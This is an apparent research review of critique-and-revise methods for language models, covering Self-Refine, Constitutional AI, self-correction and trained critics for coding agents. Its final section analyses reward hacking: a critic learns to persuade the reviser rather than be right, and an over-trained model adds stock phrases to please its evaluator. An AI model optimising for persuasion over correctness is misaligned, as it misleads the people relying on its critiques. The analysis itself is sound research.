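In a critique-and-revise method, a model writes a draft, the same model or another one criticises it, and a reviser rewrites it using the criticism. On problems with a right answer, untrained models gained little from this unless they received outside feedback on where they had gone wrong. Training has produced clearer gains, but mostly by improving critics and writers. Far fewer studies have tested whether training makes a model better at using critiques it didn't write.

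### The basic loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model for all three jobs. The model M answers a request x with a draft y₀, writes feedback f₀ on it, and rewrites it. Each later version depends on everything written so far:

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The prompts ask for feedback that points to specific phrases and suggests a concrete action. The loop stops after four rounds, or earlier if it meets a stopping condition, such as a high enough score in the feedback.

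The method worked well where quality was a matter of taste. In conversation, GPT-4's refined replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first replies. In mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its answers. The gain rose to 5 points or more when an outside source identified the model's wrong answers.

Madaan and colleagues also tested how much the content of the feedback mattered. When ChatGPT had to make programs faster, it succeeded with 23.9% of them on its first attempt and 27.5% after specific feedback. It reached 24.8% with no feedback and 26.0% with generic feedback, such as a request to improve efficiency, so generic feedback gave more than half of the gain that specific feedback did. Specific feedback mattered more when the model had to reverse the sentiment of a text, where the score was 43.2 with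 specific feedback and 31.2 with generic feedback.

When the loop failed, the critic's feedback was usually the cause. In 35 failures the researchers read by hand, the feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The reviser mishandled good feedback in only 6%. Jiang and colleagues later traced most failures to the solver, but their grader had access to the correct answer. In a pipeline without an answer key, both kinds of failure are likely.

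Small models of that period could hardly follow feedback. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, told models to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence that could contain ten. The largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.7% of the time. Much smaller models now follow far harder instructions, so the size threshold is only of historical interest.

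Their measurement of uptake has held up better. People wrote feedback on 100 summaries, and the largest model revised each summary with or without seeing it. The revisions incorporated at least one point of the feedback in 72% of cases when the model had seen it and in 15% when it hadn't. The 15% shows how often a reviser makes a requested change by coincidence. The 72% is somewhat inflated because software had picked the one revision out of 20 that most resembled the feedback.

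### Revising without the critique

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used the loop to produce training data. A model at Anthropic answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised each reply according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 and rewrote it. It did this four times for each reply. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten replies so that it would reply that way without any critique.

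They also tried asking directly for a rewrite, without a critique. Small models produced less harmful rewrites if they wrote a critique first, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. The large model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its rewrites were still generally less harmful than the originals. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the request to remove harmful content. Harmfulness is a favourable case for rewriting without a critique because the request specifies the kind of fault to fix. A reviser asked only to "correct any errors" would still have to work out that, for example, 1932 is the wrong year.

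Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That argument is weak if the critiques are often inaccurate, because an auditor who reads an overstated critique beside a sensible revision learns little about why the text changed.

Later work found less benefit from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) asked models to review their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review. Some earlier studies that reported gains had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, which kept right answers from being changed. The paper also repeated a Self-Refine task in which a model had to fit a long list of concepts into a text. Refinement had raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts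 from 44% to 67%, but a clearer initial prompt reached about 82% without refinement.

In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that even two models trained to reason at length before answering rarely wrote informative critiques of their own solutions. They tested small versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME 2024 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model never wrote an informative critique, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 8.5% of cases. Their accuracy rose by 1.6 and 0.8 points respectively, or half a problem in 30 at best. Current models are much stronger and may criticise themselves better, but a model that has overlooked an error still gets no new evidence from rereading its own answer.

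### Where the whisper differs

In all these loops, the reviser receives the critique together with the draft it criticises. Gosmar and Dahl's third agent instead receives the critique with a text the second agent has already revised, so the error may be gone.

Research on loops is therefore mainly relevant to what the second agent does. It suggests that a capable second agent could improve the answer about as well without writing a note, at least when its instructions already name the fault, as Gosmar and Dahl's did. It provides almost no evidence on whether the note helps the third agent, because no loop has an agent in that position. The research would apply more directly if the second agent left the rewriting to the third.

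Multi-agent peer review is closer to that arrangement. In *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration* (2023), several agents solve a problem separately, review one another's solutions, and attach a confidence level to each review. Each agent then revises its own solution based on the reviews it receives. On ten reasoning datasets, the method was more accurate than the alternatives tested.

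In its ablations, agents that exchanged reviews did better than agents that only showed each other their solutions. Adding confidence to the reviews helped, as did using capable and varied reviewers. But each reviewer had solved the problem before reviewing, which a reviewer in a pipeline may not have done, and the confidence levels came from untrained models, whose figures Fan and colleagues describe as unreliable. Confidence fields are therefore worth testing with current models before they are trusted.

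### Training a small critic for a large agent

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics with 4 or 8 billion parameters to advise coding agents, most of which are far larger than the critics. The agent works on a software issue for up to 150 steps. After every five or ten steps, the critic reads the record so far and checks it for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misidentifying the problem. It then adds a verdict on whether the agent is on track and a sentence or two of guidance.

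The training had two stages. In the first, the small critic learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model. It learned to name errors fairly well, but its guidance remained vague. Another model judged 132 critiques and found that 67% of Claude's gave correct and specific guidance, compared with 29% of the small critic's. Of the small critic's critiques, 53% gave guidance that was broadly right but lacked detail, and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

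The second stage aimed to improve the guidance. The student wrote ten critiques of the same situation, and a judging model picked the best and the worst for correctness and clarity. The researchers kept a pair only if the better critique met both standards and the worse one failed at least one. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair and less likely to write the other.

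The table shows the percentage of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified that each agent resolved alone, with the untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, and with the same critic after both training stages.

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
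| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 |

Gandhi and colleagues report gains of 5.6 to 16.0 points over no critic, using the better of their trained critics for each agent. Some of that improvement has little to do with critique. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs when it worked alone, and in 70% with the untrained critic. From step 100 onwards, the critic is instructed to recommend submitting before time runs out, and a fixed reminder might have achieved much of this increase. The untrained critic is therefore a fairer baseline, and training added between 4.2 and 18.0 points over it.

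The untrained critic had faults that training had to correct. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 3.6 points. An untrained 8-billion-parameter critic followed the required format less than half the time, and 19% of its outputs contained invented commands. Nearly all the errors it reported were failures by the agent to verify its work.

These gains seem to conflict with the losses Vasudev and colleagues found when their critic interrupted agents. High failure rates probably explain part of the difference, since every agent in the table fails at least 78% of the time on its own. The same critic might not help an agent that resolves most issues, and none of the six agents is close to the current frontier. The scores are also slightly inflated because the researchers ran each critic at two frequencies and reported the better result.

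A small critic can save more than it costs. With the 8-billion-parameter critic, Qwen3-Next-80B resolved more issues, and the total cost per issue fell from $0.08 to $0.03 because the agent needed fewer steps. With Opus 4.6 as critic, the same agent resolved 38.2% of issues at $0.17 per issue. The large critic is better value if an extra solved issue is worth more than about a dollar.

### Why the advice is short

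The trained critic is not allowed to write code, suggest a technical approach or tell the agent where to look. Gandhi and colleagues reasoned that a small critic is worse at programming than the agent it advises, so its detailed instructions would replace good decisions with bad ones. According to the prompt, needless interventions also make an agent second-guess itself, and long feedback is counterproductive.

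Gandhi and colleagues' own results support short advice only for weak critics. Qwen3-32B resolved 40.6% of issues when Opus 4.6 gave detailed advice, compared with 26.8% when Opus gave only general guidance. Qwen achieved this largely by copying from Opus. In a sample of 50 issues, Opus supplied more than 30% of the lines in the final solution in 23 cases with detailed advice and in one case with general guidance. The researchers call this backseat driving, but a developer who only wants the issue fixed has no obvious reason to object.

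For the small critic, training on general guidance beat training on detailed advice by 1.2 points with one agent and 0.6 with the other. Those gaps are six and three issues out of 500, too few to show that brevity helps. It is still plausible that a small model can't learn to give good detailed advice. If so, the right length for a note depends on the sender's ability, and a strong reviewer should include the fix, as the work on bug reports also suggests.

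One clear danger of detailed advice is that the receiver may act on a suggestion the critic was unsure of. In one issue, Opus mentioned two possible designs without choosing between them. The agent picked the wrong one and wrote 46 lines around a component that the correct solution doesn't contain. Repetition also failed on another issue, where the trained critic intervened 13 times, several times with much the same advice, and the agent stopped acting on it.

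### Learning from critiques instead of corrections

Critiques can also be used to train an agent, so that it doesn't need a critic when it runs. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had an expert model review every step of a student model's attempts at tasks. For each wrong step, the expert explained the mistake and gave the action the student should have taken. The researchers kept the mistake in the record, added a message marking it as wrong, and trained the student to write the explanation and then the right action. They also trained it on its correct steps, with a tenth of the weight.

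The tasks were customer service for an airline and a shop, and shopping on a simulated website. The table gives success rates in percent. "Correction" means training on the right action alone, and "critique" means training on the explanation alone. Both keep the mistake in the record.

| Task and student | Before | Correction | Critique | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
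| Service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

Training on explanations alone beat training on right actions alone in every row, by 5.0 points on average. One row accounts for much of that average, and without it the advantage is about 3 points. The result is surprising because a student trained only on explanations is never shown the right action for the steps it got wrong, unless the explanation happens to include it. Training on both beat the usual method, which replaces the mistake with the right action, by 8.4 points on average, or 5.6 without that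 row.

Explanations may have the advantage because one such as "you must confirm the customer's identity before changing a booking" applies to many later situations, while the right action applies to only one. But explanations also give the student more text to learn from at each mistake. The main comparison doesn't rule out that this extra text caused the advantage, because no group was trained on explanations that belonged to other mistakes.

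The expert could see the reference solution and the success criteria, which the student never saw. Without this information, the expert's critiques produced students that scored 7.5 points lower on average in customer service. Gemma 4 E2B reached 34.2%, slightly less than the 35.9% it reached under the usual method with a fully informed expert. Giving the expert this information mattered more than giving it a detailed prompt on what to look for.

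This also qualifies the result for Gemma 4 31B, which served as its own expert. After training on its own critiques, it improved by 4.3 points in customer service and 7.9 in shopping, but it had access to the reference solutions when it wrote those critiques. Its gains therefore do not contradict the poor record of self-correction without outside information.

Imitating the expert's successful work was much less reliable. In customer service, it did slightly better than critiques for the two smaller Gemma models. In shopping, students trained this way succeeded in 15% to 19% of cases, worse than before training, because they kept searching without buying anything.

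Zeng and colleagues measured how well the student acts without criticism, so their results don't show whether it would make better use of a reviewer's note. The results also suggest a second use for the notes a pipeline collects, if someone can check which notes were right.

### Training a model to check itself

Xu and colleagues built Double-Checker's training set by having a strong model solve a problem and then critique the solution, with a hint about whether the answer was correct. If the answer was wrong, a strong model revised the solution, and the researchers kept the example only if the new answer was right. The full set, which also included ordinary worked solutions, had 1,730 examples. The trained model critiques its latest solution and tries again until it judges the answer correct or reaches a set number of rounds.

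Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and the GPQA science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 51.1% to 61.9% and the 32-billion-parameter model's rose from 64.3% to 75.4%. Training on the same problems without critiques gave 53.9% and 71.6%, respectively.

The critique loop helped the smaller model much more than the larger one. On AIME 2024, training raised the smaller model's first-answer accuracy only from 56.7% to 57.3%, and three rounds of critique then raised it to about 66%. Training raised the larger model's first-answer accuracy from 72.1% to 77.7%, and the loop added about 2 points. Learning to criticise helped the larger model mostly by making it better at solving problems, much as in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

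The smaller model's gain on GPQA is somewhat suspect. Before training, the model scored 20.7% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. It must often have failed to produce a usable answer, and a second round could fix that without any insight into the first. Three extra rounds also raised the number of generated tokens per AIME problem from 13,500 to 24,900, and the baselines didn't include a vote among several attempts using a similar number of tokens.

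Methods that train the receiver are rarer. MASCAL trains a receiver to act on confidence figures. Zeng and colleagues mention two others, one that trains a model to revise its response using a teacher's critique and one that trains an agent to revise its actions using a separate critic's feedback. Both address the failure where a receiver reads a good critique but changes nothing.

### Right or merely persuasive

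The obvious way to train a critic to improve revisions is to reward it when the revision succeeds. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this for programs. The critic comments on a faulty program, a fixed model rewrites it, and the critic is rewarded if the new version works. Double-Checker took its critique format from this work, and its filter applies the same idea to choosing training examples.

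The critic may learn to persuade the reviser whether or not its notes are right. How serious this risk is depends on what training rewards. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the reviser fixed 60 and spoiled 70. Suppose a more forceful tone makes the reviser twice as likely to act on any note, good or bad. The table adds a more careful reviewer that flags only 70 sound drafts.

| Sound drafts flagged | Tone | Fixed | Spoiled | Reward for any change | Reward for net improvement |
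|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | Plain | 60 | 70 | 130 | −10 |
| 140 | Forceful | 120 | 140 | 260 | −20 |
| 70 | Plain | 60 | 35 | 95 | +25 |
| 70 | Forceful | 120 | 70 | 190 | +50 |

A critic rewarded for any change to a draft always gains by being forceful, even when it makes the drafts worse. Rewarding net improvement removes this incentive for a careless critic but still teaches a careful one to be forceful, which doubles the number of drafts it spoils as well as the number it fixes. This is acceptable as long as the critic stays as accurate as it was in training. On unfamiliar texts, the critic makes more mistakes, and its forcefulness makes the reviser more likely to follow them.

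There is good evidence that models learn to produce whatever their evaluators favor. Kenton and colleagues' critic won by writing more until they capped its length. Bai and colleagues saw a similar problem in the later stage of Constitutional AI, which rewarded a model according to another model's preferences. With too much training, the model became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

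The critic trained on working programs, whose reward depended on an outside check, provides evidence on the other side. It raised success rates even for programmers stronger than the one it had trained with, and it reduced the number of errors that revision introduced. A critic that had only learned to get its own reviser to accept its critiques would be unlikely to do either. But these results don't show how receivers respond to the trained critic when it is wrong, and no published experiment appears to have measured that before and after training.

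Gandhi and colleagues avoided rewarding influence. They didn't select critiques by whether the agent succeeded, because success depends more on the agent than on the critic. Their preference stage rewards critiques that a judge considers correct and clear, so the critic could learn to write whatever the judge rates highly. The hidden tests that decide whether an issue is resolved offer some protection, because the judge's ratings don't affect them.

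Their objection applies to Double-Checker's filter as well. A strong reviser often finds the right answer whatever the critique says, so the filter will keep some useless critiques. A better reward would subtract what the reviser achieves alone:

reward = success rate with the note − success rate without it

A useless note would then get no reward, and a note that spoils a sound draft would get a negative one. The developer has to run the reviser several times in each condition, which takes a lot of compute, and needs a way to check the result, such as running programs or comparing answers. For an essay or a report, the only check is usually another model's opinion, so a persuasive critic may get the same reward as a correct one.
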